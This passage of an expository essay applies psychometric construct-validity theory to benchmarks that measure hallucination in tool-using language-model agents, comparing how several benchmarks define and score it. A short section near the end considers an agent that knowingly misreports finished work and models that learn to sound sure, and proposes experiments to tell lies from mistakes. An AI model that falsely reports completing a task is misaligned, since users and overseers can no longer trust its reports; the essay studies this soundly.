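# Construct Validity of Benchmarks for Hallucination in Language Model Agents

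## What does it mean for a hallucination benchmark to be valid?

A hallucination benchmark for agents is a set of tasks that researchers use to estimate how often a language model asserts or acts on something false while using tools on a computer. A language model, which is a program that produces text in response to text, becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. At each step, the model chooses an action, such as clicking a button, querying a database or sending a message, and receives the result. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and prompts is called the scaffold. The full record of one run, including the model's reasoning, its actions and whatever the environment returned, is called a trajectory. Researchers define hallucination in competing ways, but as a starting definition, a hallucinated action is one based on something false or fabricated about the task,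 the history or the environment.

Suppose that a customer asks a support agent for a refund. The agent looks up the order, the lookup fails, and the agent fills in a plausible order number and pays. If a chatbot had merely stated the wrong number, the customer could have checked it before anything happened. Here the money has gone to a stranger. The payment confirmation also now sits in the agent's context as a genuine record, and later steps build on it. (To speak of the agent's "false belief" is shorthand for a false proposition on which its output relies; nothing here turns on whether models have beliefs.)

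To find out how often this happens, researchers write a set of such tasks, called items, fix a rule for marking each run right or wrong, and average the marks into a score. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, date the use of shared datasets as benchmarks to the 1980s. By then, psychologists had been arguing for decades about validity, which concerns when a test score justifies a conclusion. Their tests have nearly the same parts as a benchmark, with items, a marking rule, test-takers and an overall score. Psychologists use the word construct for a property that a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. An agent's tendency to hallucinate is also a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the score.

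### One score and three claims

If an agent takes a hallucinated action on 24 of a benchmark's 200 items, a reader might claim that the agent failed 12% of these items, that it is prone to hallucinate, or that it is safe to deploy.

"Failed 12% of these items" is a report of what happened. It holds if the marks are correct and the arithmetic is right.

The claim that an agent "is prone to hallucinate" covers tasks that nobody has yet given it, so the 200 items serve as a sample. If the developers had drawn them at random from a defined population of tasks, the usual 95% interval around 12% would run from about 7.5% to 16.5%. Without such a population, the interval has no clear meaning, and benchmark builders often choose data because it is available, not because it is representative. "Prone" also needs a definition. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains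 a construct through statements that people with a given attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y with a certain probability. Until someone specifies the situations, 12% could be high or low, and it might be a very good result on items built to provoke fabrication.

The claim that an agent "is safe to deploy" goes even further beyond the score. If every real task contains ten points at which the agent could go wrong, and the 12% applies independently at each, then the chance of at least one hallucinated action per task is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. If only one real task in fifty contains such a point, the chance is 0.02 × 0.12, or 0.24%. The score is compatible with either figure. Even with the right figure, we would still need to know how much harm a false action does, whether anybody catches it in time, and what the alternative to the agent is. Kane (1990) pointed out in *An Argument-based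 Approach to Validation* that justifying an action by a test score requires additional assumptions about the relative value of the possible outcomes.

So the question "is this benchmark valid?" has no single answer. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", and that a test may support some inferences and not others. Messick similarly argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what scores mean, and that scores depend on the respondents and the setting as well as the items. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) observes that a scale validated on people does not stay valid merely because a model can answer it plausibly. Lin also argues that more ambitious claims need stronger evidence. Accuracy and consistency may be enough when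 a researcher uses a model to sort text, but a psychological claim about the model itself needs much more.

### Six kinds of evidence

Messick sorted the evidence that could support an interpretation into six aspects. The right-hand column gives examples of findings that would support reading the 12% as a tendency to hallucinate or, in the last row, acting on it.

| Aspect | What it concerns | Hallucination example |
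|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the tasks are relevant to the construct and represent all its important parts | The items cover invented tool results and false reports of finished work as well as invented facts |
| Substantive | Whether responses come from the processes that the theory assumes | Trajectories show the agent making up a file name after a failed search, not copying it from a misprinted instruction |
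| Structural | Whether the scoring rule fits the structure of the construct | The score weights an invented bank account and an invented middle initial as the theory of the construct would |
| Generalisability | Whether the interpretation holds across tasks, settings, occasions and raters | The rate stays near 12% with fresh tasks and a different rater |
| External | Whether scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts | Agents with high rates also make more false reports at work, while the length of their messages makes no difference |
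| Consequential | What values the interpretation carries and what follows from using the scores | After a company selects agents by this rate, its customers meet fewer false actions, and not simply more refusals |

Messick held that these six bear jointly on one judgement and are not separate validities from which a developer may pick. No one form of evidence is indispensable, but a developer who leaves one out must justify the omission. Correlations between scores had dominated validation, but he thought that experiments were probably more illuminating, and that direct study of the processes behind a response, such as asking people to think aloud while they solve a problem, was possibly the most illuminating. An agent's trajectory provides similar evidence with little extra work, although the reasoning a model writes down may not match the computation that produced its action.

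The consequential aspect of validity draws most of the objections, partly because people take it to mean that a test with bad effects is invalid. Messick held the narrower view that bad effects count against validity only when they result from a flaw in the test or in how its scores are interpreted. Suppose a vendor loses a contract because its agent scored 12%. If the agent does fabricate more than its rivals, the loss is a matter of policy. If the agent lost points for writing dates in an unfamiliar format, the score was misinterpreted, and the loss is evidence of that.

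### How a consistent score can mislead

That vendor's trouble with dates is an example of construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores differ for reasons unrelated to the property being measured. Messick counted it as one of two major threats to validity. The other is construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out part of the property. A benchmark consisting only of requests for non-existent files has this defect if people read its score as a measure of the general tendency to hallucinate, since an agent could pass every item and still report work it never did. Messick wrote that both threats are at work in all assessments.

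Irrelevant variance can push a score in either direction. When a benchmark presents web pages as cluttered screenshots, an agent that reads images poorly will act on things that are not there, and its measured hallucination rate will be too high. The rate may be too low if the agent's training data contained the items, or if clumsy wording reveals that an item is a trap. People can disagree about what counts as irrelevant, as Messick admitted. Communication skill is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", the broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted. Similarly, someone who cares about every false action, whatever its cause, will want to include the errors caused by misreading screenshots.

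Neither threat shows up in a check of reliability, which is the consistency of scores over repeated runs, items or raters. The reason is easiest to see if one splits the variation in scores among agents into three uncorrelated parts: C, which comes from the construct; S, which comes from some stable but irrelevant source such as image reading; and E, random error. Then

reliability = (C + S) / (C + S + E)

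while the share of variation that the construct explains is only C / (C + S + E). With C = 20, S = 70 and E = 10, reliability is 0.90, which most testers would welcome, and the construct accounts for 20% of the differences between agents. Running every item many more times shrinks E and lifts reliability towards 1. The construct's share then creeps up to 20/90, or 22%, and stops there. The ranking of agents would be extremely stable, and it would mostly be a ranking of how well they read screenshots.

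Cronbach and Meehl showed how a researcher can sometimes set bounds on how much of a test's reliable variance reflects the construct. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound for the relevant share, which then lies between 36% and 84%. This range is wide, but it is more informative than just stating that the test "is valid".

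They also warned that high internal consistency, meaning strong correlations among a test's items, may lower validity. Fifty variations on the missing file would correlate more strongly with one another than fifty varied tasks would, but they would cover less of the construct. Lin describes a version of this problem specific to language models. Because developers train models to be agreeable, the models may endorse nearly every socially desirable item on a questionnaire. The items then correlate strongly, which raises the standard coefficient of consistency, but the answers no longer distinguish one trait from another. Consistency is still necessary, and models often lack it. Lin reports that trivial changes to a prompt's format can change accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

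### Three accounts of construct validity

We have so far used the word "construct" without saying what kind of thing a construct is. Theorists disagree about this, and their disagreement affects what a benchmark developer should do.

Cronbach and Meehl held that saying what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called the interlocking set of these laws a nomological network. The laws can connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observables, or constructs with other constructs, but at least a few must involve observables. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that it correlates with fellow students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety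 scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results make ambition look like a poor explanation. A network for hallucination might include the propositions that the hallucination rate rises when the task withholds a needed fact, that it falls when the agent has a reliable way to look the fact up, and that agents that fabricate in one kind of task tend to do so in others.

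According to Cronbach and Meehl, a failed prediction from the network could mean that the test does not measure the construct, that the theory is wrong, or that the experiment was flawed. Strauss and Smith (2009), in *Construct Validity*, therefore treat validation as a test of both the measure and the theory. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists quantify validity with such networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

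Messick and Kane shifted the focus of validation from the construct to the inferences drawn from scores. Kane complained that testers could learn from the professional literature how to collect each kind of evidence but very little about which kind they needed, so they were free to collect whatever was easiest. He proposed that they first write out the interpretive argument, which contains all the inferences and assumptions that lead from the score to the conclusion or decision. They would then evaluate that reasoning in a separate validity argument, spending most of their effort on the weakest assumptions. Messick thought the method helpful but not foolproof, because the interpretive argument may itself be incomplete. Kane had worked through a test for placing students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and Messick noticed that he had never examined the total score, which let strength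 in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. A single hallucination rate similarly lets good performance in some areas make up for poor performance in others.

On the third account, set out in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Validation research should therefore study how the attribute affects the score, not how it relates to other attributes. *The end of construct validity* (Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues, 2009) later argued that validity is a property of the instrument rather than of interpretations, namely the instrument's sensitivity to variation in the attribute. On this account, saying that a model "failed 12% of these items" involves no measurement of an attribute. Saying that it "is prone to hallucinate"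 does, and the claim depends on whether such a propensity exists in the model. Judging that it "is safe to deploy" is a decision that validity is relevant to but cannot settle.

### Which account suits language models?

The philosopher Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for Cronbach and Meehl. His objection to the causal account is that it demands too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, say, as an inner attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He considers three ways out for the causal realist:

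- The realist could appeal to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to components inside it. Freiesleben replies that its successes mostly concern narrow matters, such as a model's handling of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.
- The realist could give up talk of capabilities in models altogether. To Freiesleben this is too strict, because people find such talk useful for describing and predicting what models do.
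- The realist could identify a capability with the behaviour itself. But one behaviour does not generally cause another, so what remains is a pattern of associations, and that is a network in all but name.

Freiesleben argues that Messick and Kane spread validity over so many considerations, including ethical ones, that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it, and that they give little help in working out what a test measures. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them. The network gives a construct meaning without committing researchers to the construct's existence. It is also more practical for models than for people, because a researcher can easily run the same model through many more tests. Freiesleben would have developers draw up the network first, then build benchmarks for the narrow tasks in it, then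 check whether scores correlate, or don't, as the network predicts. When theory and data clash, he would usually suspect the benchmark first.

An inferentialist has a good answer to this, at least for hallucination. Kane distinguished theoretical constructs from observable attributes, and how often an agent takes a certain kind of false action over a specified range of tasks looks like an observable attribute. A claim about that frequency requires sound sampling and marking, but not a theory of what hallucination is. A nomological network also can't determine whether 12% is low enough for a hospital. Freiesleben partly concedes this when he says that the inferential tradition will have more to contribute once attention turns to the legal and ethical implications of scores. For hallucination in agents, attention has already turned to those implications, because people want the score in order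 to decide what to let the agent do.

A causal realist would reply that scores can cohere without measuring hallucination. Borsboom and colleagues wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". For example, five hallucination tests that all rely on the same faulty rater will agree with one another. Lin similarly argues that favourable statistics leave open what, if anything, in the model the score refers to. Freiesleben answers that if a causal structure does exist, it will produce correlations, so fitting the network is at least necessary. That seems right, but it does not make fit sufficient. The realist could also point out that researchers can intervene on models in ways they cannot on people. Withholding a fact from the prompt and seeing the hallucination rate rise is a start, though it changes the agent's situation and not its propensity to hallucinate. Retraining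 the model to change that propensity, then checking that the score changes accordingly, would come closer to what the causal account requires.

On balance, the choice of approach depends on the claim. A decision to deploy needs an explicit argument of the kind Kane describes, whatever one thinks about constructs. The claim that an agent is prone to hallucinate, as a general trait, needs a nomological network, preferably backed by experiments. Such a network is harder to build for hallucination than for reasoning, the example Freiesleben works out, because developers of reasoning benchmarks can borrow a mature theory of human cognitive abilities. He supplies no counterpart for hallucination. Cronbach and Meehl describe how people who use the same word with different networks in mind can disagree about what a test measures. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and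 another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

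## What counts as a hallucination when a model acts?

Researchers who study hallucination are in much the same position as Cronbach and Meehl's two psychologists. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, offer a scheme for finding where such a disagreement lies. They take it from the political scientists Adcock and Collier, and it has four levels:

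- The background concept is the whole range of things that people mean by a word.
- The systematised concept is one explicit formulation that somebody has picked from that range.
- The measurement instrument is the procedure that turns this formulation into marks. It might be a set of tasks with a scoring rule and a judge model, which is a language model that labels another model's output.
- The measurements are the marks on individual outputs.

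To measure how often a system produces demeaning text, for example, a researcher might choose a definition, break it into linguistic patterns such as comparing a social group to animals or to a disease, and train a classifier to detect those patterns. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers tend to skip the second level and go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose developers gave crowdworkers only a broad definition. The workers had to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is, and these may have contradicted one another. Developers can take the same shortcut with hallucination. If they tell a judge model only to mark whether the agent hallucinated, the meaning of the word depends on the judge's training, and nobody can inspect that meaning.

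Writing down the systematised concept separates two questions. The conceptual question is whether the definition captures what we care about, and a hospital manager can debate it without reading any code. The operational question is whether the instrument records what the definition describes.

Developers of hallucination benchmarks for agents often do write a definition down. The trouble is that they have written down different ones.

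### Definitions written for agents

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination for an agent that alternates written reasoning with actions. An action is a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the agent's actions and their results, or the agent's current observation of its environment, such as the text of a web page. For example, an agent is unfaithful to its instructions if it calls functions outside the permitted set, to its history if it repeats a completed step, and to its observations if it clicks a button that isn't there.

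Zhang and colleagues also call hallucinated actions a subset of wrong actions, which they define as incorrect or suboptimal actions that lead to a failed or unwanted outcome. Wrong actions can have other causes, including unfamiliar software, poor planning and a context window too short to hold the earlier steps. Their scoring has a third class, "incomplete", for an agent that keeps searching without progress and neither fabricates anything nor reports that the task is impossible.

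In one case from Zhang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated company had to message the chief technology officer about taking some code repositories down. She asked how long they would be offline. The agent replied that the inspection should take about one to two weeks, though nothing in its context supported any estimate. Zhang and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the agent invented the figure, so classifying the reply doesn't require knowing how long the inspection would really have taken.

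Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, define hallucination by the result. Let τ be a trajectory, y(τ) the answer it produces and g the reference answer. They consider only runs that end in a coherent and plausible answer, and among those

τ is hallucinated if and only if y(τ) ≠ g.

To find the step responsible, they imagine replacing step t with a correct version and letting the agent carry on from there. Call the resulting trajectory τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The hallucinated steps are those whose correction repairs the answer, and the earliest of them, t\*, bears the responsibility:

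H(τ) = { t : y(τ) ≠ g and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = g }

t\* = the smallest t in H(τ)

This definition is precise and useful for debugging, but it extends "hallucination" well beyond its usual meaning. Under it, an agent that reads every page correctly and then makes an arithmetic error has hallucinated. AgentHallu's categories include mathematical reasoning errors, badly chosen subgoals, and calls to unnecessary tools.

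H(τ) can also be empty even though the run is a hallucination. Suppose an agent copies a price wrongly at step 2 and a quantity wrongly at step 5, and would repeat the second mistake on any rerun. Correcting either step alone leaves the other value wrong, so no single correction repairs the total and no step counts as responsible. Agents also behave somewhat randomly, so the same correction may repair the answer on one rerun and not on the next. Each correction therefore has a probability of repairing the answer, and the developer needs to set a threshold above which the step counts as responsible.

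Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to find a form that all such definitions share. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source. Someone who works on factual questions would call it correct. To settle such cases, Liu and colleagues ask the developer to specify:

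- a reference world W, made up of the possible states, the possible histories of interaction, and the rules that say which combinations are allowed;
- a view V, which is the part of that world that is available to the model for a given input;
- a conflict policy P, which fixes what takes precedence when sources disagree.

Together, W and P determine a truth function that assigns "true", "false" or "unknown" to each atomic claim in the output. The output contains a hallucination if and only if the function assigns "false" to at least one claim that the user can observe.

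In the paper's example for agents, a user tells the agent to click "Submit" on a payment page whose only two buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a submit button. The reference world is the structure of the page, and under the conflict policy the page overrides the instructions. The agent has hallucinated because its action and reasoning falsely imply that a submit button exists.

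Liu and colleagues don't count a claim as a hallucination if it is marked unknown, as in their example of a model that makes up a population for the fictional country of Freedonia. By the same reasoning, the estimate of one to two weeks wouldn't count unless the reference world happened to include the length of the inspection. A developer could still count it by extracting a further claim from the reply, that the agent has grounds for its estimate, and marking that claim false. Liu and colleagues accept that claim extraction is a design choice, that a conflict policy may be subjective, and that in open-ended settings W has to be a bounded, dated source rather than everything that is true. Developers who use the framework can still disagree about these choices, but they have to state them publicly.

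*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a framework that defines hallucination by lack of support, whether or not the claim is true. After every step, the evaluator adds the tool the agent used, its input and its result to an evidence bank. Step t is a hallucination if a language model judges that the agent's written thought at that step is not grounded in E₍ₜ₋₁₎, the contents of the evidence bank before that step. A trajectory's score is the proportion of its steps that are hallucinations. Under this definition, an agent that correctly recalls the capital of France from training without looking it up has hallucinated. This suits the framework's purpose, which is to test whether an agent can choose and use the right tools, because answering from memory doesn't demonstrate that. For a financial company that requires its agent to check every balance, the definition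 is also close to the actual rule. It would be a poor choice for measuring how often an agent is wrong.

Benchmarks also differ in what they judge. MIRAGE-Bench classifies the agent's next action using the accompanying reasoning, while TRACE checks only the thought for hallucination. TRACE's hallucination score may therefore miss an absurd action that follows a bland thought.

### Hallucination as confident error

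Unlike these definitions, the one Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) give in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* requires confidence. They define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, and count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They argue that a wrong answer with a warning is less dangerous because the reader has a cue to check it.

Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Thirty-two of them (35%) define hallucination as confident error, 36 as any factual error, 19 as output that is unfaithful to a source, and four as output that contradicts itself. The two audited papers with titles about hallucination in tool-using models both count any factual error. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Twenty-three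 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that they had done so in their own work. The sample is small and voluntary, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Wallach and colleagues would expect such a gap in a field that seldom states its systematised concept.

Kim and colleagues then divide hallucinations by whether the model could have got the answer right. They ask the question again in other words, with other instructions, or with different settings for how randomly the model picks its words, without adding any hints. If the model answers the original question correctly, there is nothing to label. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels:

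- It is a semantic illusion if at least one version of the question produces the correct answer. The knowledge is accessible, and the model applies it inconsistently.
- It is an expressed uncertainty if no version produces the correct answer and at least one produces an admission of doubt.
- It is a confabulation if every version produces a committed wrong answer. The knowledge is probably absent or out of reach.

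The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah.

The labels depend on how many paraphrases of a question are tested, so Kim and colleagues tested up to 30 per question. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those from the full set (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.8). Adding paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the researchers treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge.

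However, a single correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. A model that guesses, with a 5% chance of being right on each independent try, has a 40% chance of being right at least once in 10 tries and a 79% chance in 30. For the median semantic illusion, one of the two models tested answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly, and the other 13%. The labels settle down instead of drifting steadily towards "illusion", which suggests that guessing isn't the main cause, but it may well account for some cases.

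The rule has a more serious problem with confidence. The label "expressed uncertainty" requires only that the model express doubt under some version of the question, not in its original answer. A model can therefore state a falsehood with complete confidence and not be counted as hallucinating, because it would have admitted doubt if asked differently. Conversely, if a model first says "I don't know" and then answers a paraphrase correctly, the rule labels the question a semantic illusion, which is a type of hallucination. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, the systematised concept is sound enough, but the instrument measures something else.

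The effect on the numbers is large. Kim and colleagues used two sets of instructions. The first asked only for an answer, and the second also invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| Share of wrongly answered questions | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Hallucinations (the top two rows) fall from 98% of errors to 68%, although the models' original answers may not have changed. By definition, a question is in the confabulation group only if the model gave a committed wrong answer to the original prompt. So if that prompt was the same in both columns, nearly all of the remaining 32% were confident falsehoods when the model first gave them.

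This matters for what Kim and colleagues conclude from re-evaluating 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They tested the methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two fairly small models, which answered trivia and other short factual questions from memory. When the models had the invitation, seven detectors that rely on estimates of uncertainty gave their highest average scores to responses labeled as expressed uncertainty (0.57, against 0.42 for both kinds of hallucination). Kim and colleagues consider this a failure because these responses are supposedly not hallucinations. But if most of the responses were confident falsehoods, the detectors flagged them correctly. The same pattern appears without the invitation, where the label fits better, but there it is based on 2% of the errors.

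Kim and colleagues' result about correction is better supported. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. This comparison could be circular, since a confabulation is by definition an error that rewording does not fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original question, and that the gap also holds for methods that don't use rewording. Their reply weakens the objection, but we should still expect a method that adds no information to do poorly on questions the model has never got right. Stronger evidence comes from methods that supply outside knowledge, which fixed only about 20% of confabulations and did better on semantic illusions.

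The detection results are less clear. Without the invitation, the uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions. With it, they missed 50% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions, but the methods varied so much (a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for confabulations) that the averages are a poor guide to any one method. Among the uncertainty signals, those from inside the model detected confabulations best and cues in the wording detected them worst, as one would expect when answers contain no sign of doubt.

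Kim and colleagues did not test any agents, and their definition needs some work before it applies to agents, because an action such as a click does not show how confident the agent is. For example, an agent might write "this is probably the right account" and then transfer the money as if it were certain.

### A message to the wrong person

A case from MIRAGE-Bench shows how much the definitions differ. An agent in a simulated company has to tell several users about problems with their passwords. It has just messaged Mike Chen, and Mark Johnson is next.

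1. To open Mark's chat, the agent should click element 57 and then type Mark's name. Instead, it issues a single malformed command that puts the name inside the click. The page does not change and still shows the chat with Mike.
2. The agent takes it that the chat has switched and sends Mark's message, with his password information, to Mike.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the malformed click to the agent's limited knowledge of how web pages work. The click is an error but not a hallucination. The agent hallucinates at step 2, when it disregards what is on the page.

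By AgentHallu's formulas, the hallucination comes at step 1. If the reference result is that each user receives their own message, a correct click at step 1 would have achieved it, because Mark's chat would have opened and the message would have reached him. Correcting step 2 would also have repaired the result, but step 1 is earlier. The two benchmarks would therefore place the hallucination at different steps in the same run. A developer who followed AgentHallu would improve the agent's clicking, while one who followed MIRAGE-Bench would teach it to check the page.

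For Liu and colleagues, the claim that Mark's chat is open is false at step 2. Whether step 1 contains a false claim depends on what the reference world W includes. If W includes only the contents of the page, step 1 contains no false claim, because element 57 exists. If W also includes the rules for issuing commands, the agent has falsely implied that a click can carry a name.

TRACE would flag step 2 if the agent wrote something like "I am now in Mark's chat", because the latest item in the evidence bank shows Mike's. It would have less to check if the agent wrote only "Next, I will send the message".

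To apply Kim and colleagues' definition, we would have to freeze the run before step 2, reword the instructions and the page in several ways, and check whether the agent ever correctly identifies where it is. If it does, the error is a semantic illusion. If it never does, the error would count as a confabulation, even though a confabulation is supposed to reflect knowledge that the model lacks or cannot access, and here the fact is on the screen.

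Now suppose the page was only slow. It still shows Mike's chat when the agent looks, but the agent ignores this and sends the message. By the time the message goes out, the chat has switched to Mark, so no harm is done.

| Definition | Is the malformed click a hallucination? | Is the message to Mike a hallucination? | Is the lucky message to Mark a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE-Bench | No | Yes | Yes by faithfulness, no if hallucinated actions must be wrong ones |
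| AgentHallu | Yes, and it bears the responsibility | Yes, but it is not the earliest | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Only if W includes the rules for commands | Yes | Yes if W is the page as the agent saw it, no if W is the live page |
| TRACE | No, if the thought only states a plan | Yes, if the thought states that the chat has switched | The same |
| Kim and colleagues | Unclear, as the agent asserts nothing | Yes, if the agent shows no doubt | Depends on the answer key |

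The lucky case exposes a tension within MIRAGE-Bench. The action is a hallucination because the agent was unfaithful to its observation, but it can't belong to a subset of wrong actions because the outcome was fine. In practice, MIRAGE-Bench scores faithfulness. It is a snapshot test, which freezes a trajectory just before a risky decision and asks only for the next action, so the outcome never affects the score.

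Over many runs, these differences affect both the hallucination rate and which changes to the agent alter it. Suppose an agent contradicts its observations in 24 of 200 runs but still gets the right result in ten of them, and 30 other runs fail because of bad arithmetic or planning. Counting runs with an unfaithful action gives a hallucination rate of 12%. Counting runs with a wrong result gives 44 out of 200, or 22%. If the developer then improves the agent's arithmetic and planning so that only five of those 30 runs fail, the second rate drops to 9.5% and the first stays at 12%. Under the second definition, the developer could truthfully report that hallucinations had more than halved, even though the agent contradicts its observations as often as before.

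If a benchmark is meant to measure how prone an agent is to hallucinate, it seems better to count the lucky message, since the agent made the same mistake and will not always be lucky. Outcomes matter more when deciding whether to deploy an agent, and the mathematical slip that AgentHallu includes may harm a customer as much as the imaginary button. However, "failure rate" would be a clearer name for a score based on outcomes.

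### Telling hallucination from other errors

Most of these definitions depend on separating hallucination from some other kind of failure. For Liu and colleagues, an agent hallucinates when it has a false picture of the world, and plans badly when it has a correct picture but chooses the wrong action. The message to Mike could be either kind of failure. It would be bad planning if the agent registered that Mike's chat was open and sent the message there anyway, which it may have done.

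A developer could investigate by copying the run several times from just before the message was sent. In some copies, the developer asks the agent whose chat is open, and in the others the agent carries on without being asked. If the agent answers "Mark", a false belief is the likely explanation. An answer of "Mike" is harder to interpret, because the question may have prompted the agent to look at the page properly for the first time. A third set of copies would therefore help, in which a banner on the page shows whose chat is open. If the misdirected messages stop, the agent had probably lost track of where it was. If they continue, the problem is more likely in how it plans.

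Errors caused by missing knowledge are harder to classify, because researchers disagree about whether they count as hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues removed failures caused by a lack of domain knowledge when they built their test cases. Kim and colleagues classify a confident error caused by missing knowledge as a confabulation, one of their two main types of hallucination. Zhang and colleagues mean knowledge of how to operate a web page, while Kim and colleagues mean facts about the world, but an agent's errors won't always fit only one of these categories. For example, an agent that invents a parameter for a function it has never seen lacks knowledge of the software and also asserts something false about it. A developer can test for missing knowledge by supplying it. If the malformed clicks disappear once the agent has the documentation for the click command, missing knowledge was the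 cause. No experiment can settle whether to call the clicks hallucinations, because that depends on how the term is defined.

MIRAGE-Bench counts an action that violates the task's objective as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues put an agent that understands the goal but ignores it in a separate category, failure to follow instructions. They would presumably still say that an agent that misreads the goal is hallucinating, since the instructions are part of the reference world and the agent has a false belief about them. Asking the agent to restate the task at the point of failure gives some indication of whether it misread the goal or ignored it. If it says that its task is to send Mark's details to Mike, it has misread the goal. This test only works when the instructions have a definite meaning. An agent told to "let Mike and Mark know about their passwords" might reasonably send one message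 to both, and a benchmark that marks this as unfaithful penalises a legitimate reading.

The last boundary is between hallucinating and knowingly misreporting. Suppose the agent notices its mistake, writes in its reasoning that the message went to Mike, and then tells the user that it has notified Mark. Under Liu and colleagues' formal definition, this is a hallucination because the report is visible to the user and contains a false claim. Yet they also say they mean to exclude errors of incentive, in which a model may know that it is uncertain but has learned to sound sure. This exclusion conflicts with the formal definition, and a benchmark based on that definition will count both mistaken and deceptive agents as hallucinating.

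The test used by Kim and colleagues doesn't separate misreporting from confusion either. It applies the label "semantic illusion" when an agent answers at least one version of the question correctly. An agent that misreports under one prompt and tells the truth under another would therefore get the same label as an agent that was confused.

The trajectory may help distinguish a mistake from a lie. If the agent recorded the failure and later denied it, it wasn't simply ignorant, though in a long run it may have lost track of the earlier step. If it recorded nothing, we can't infer much, because its written reasoning may be incomplete. A developer could also keep the information fixed and change only what the agent stands to gain, for instance by telling it in half of the runs that an incomplete task carries no penalty. If false reports are rarer in those runs, incentives were producing some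 of them. The invitation to say "I don't know" was a mild version of this experiment. About nine in ten of the confabulations turned into expressed uncertainty, even though the models received no new facts. This kind of comparison can show that incentives matter across a set of runs, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular false report was a mistake or a lie.

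## Do the test cases cover the ways agents hallucinate?

Suppose the company with the refund agent has chosen a definition of hallucination and writes two hundred test items about failed lookups, because those are easy to write. The test would miss invented company policies and refunds that the agent reports but never made, a problem called construct underrepresentation. To avoid it, the company needs what Messick called content evidence, which concerns the relevance and coverage of the items.

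### How to collect content evidence

Most of this evidence comes from the way developers write the test. For a hallucination benchmark, the procedure might go as follows:

1. Define the domain. For the refund agent, it could be every decision between a customer's first message and the closing of the case, made with the tools the company uses now.
2. Write a blueprint, which is a grid that divides the domain into cells and sets the number of items for each.
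3. Fill the cells with items, preferably by sampling records of real work.
4. Have experts rate how relevant each item is.
5. Audit the items for errors, such as a wrong answer key or a question with two defensible answers.

A blueprint for hallucination could have three dimensions. The first is the kind of false belief: the agent may invent a fact, contradict evidence it has seen, rely on outdated information, or treat an unfinished task as finished. The second is the source of the information it gets wrong, which might be the instructions, its own history, the environment or a message from someone. The third is the consequence of the action, which may be harmless, reversible or irreversible. That makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations. Some can't occur, but the developer at least has to notice the ones that can.

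For the fourth step, the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple summary in 1975. Each expert decides whether an item is essential. If n out of N experts think so, the item's content validity ratio is

(n − N/2) / (N/2)

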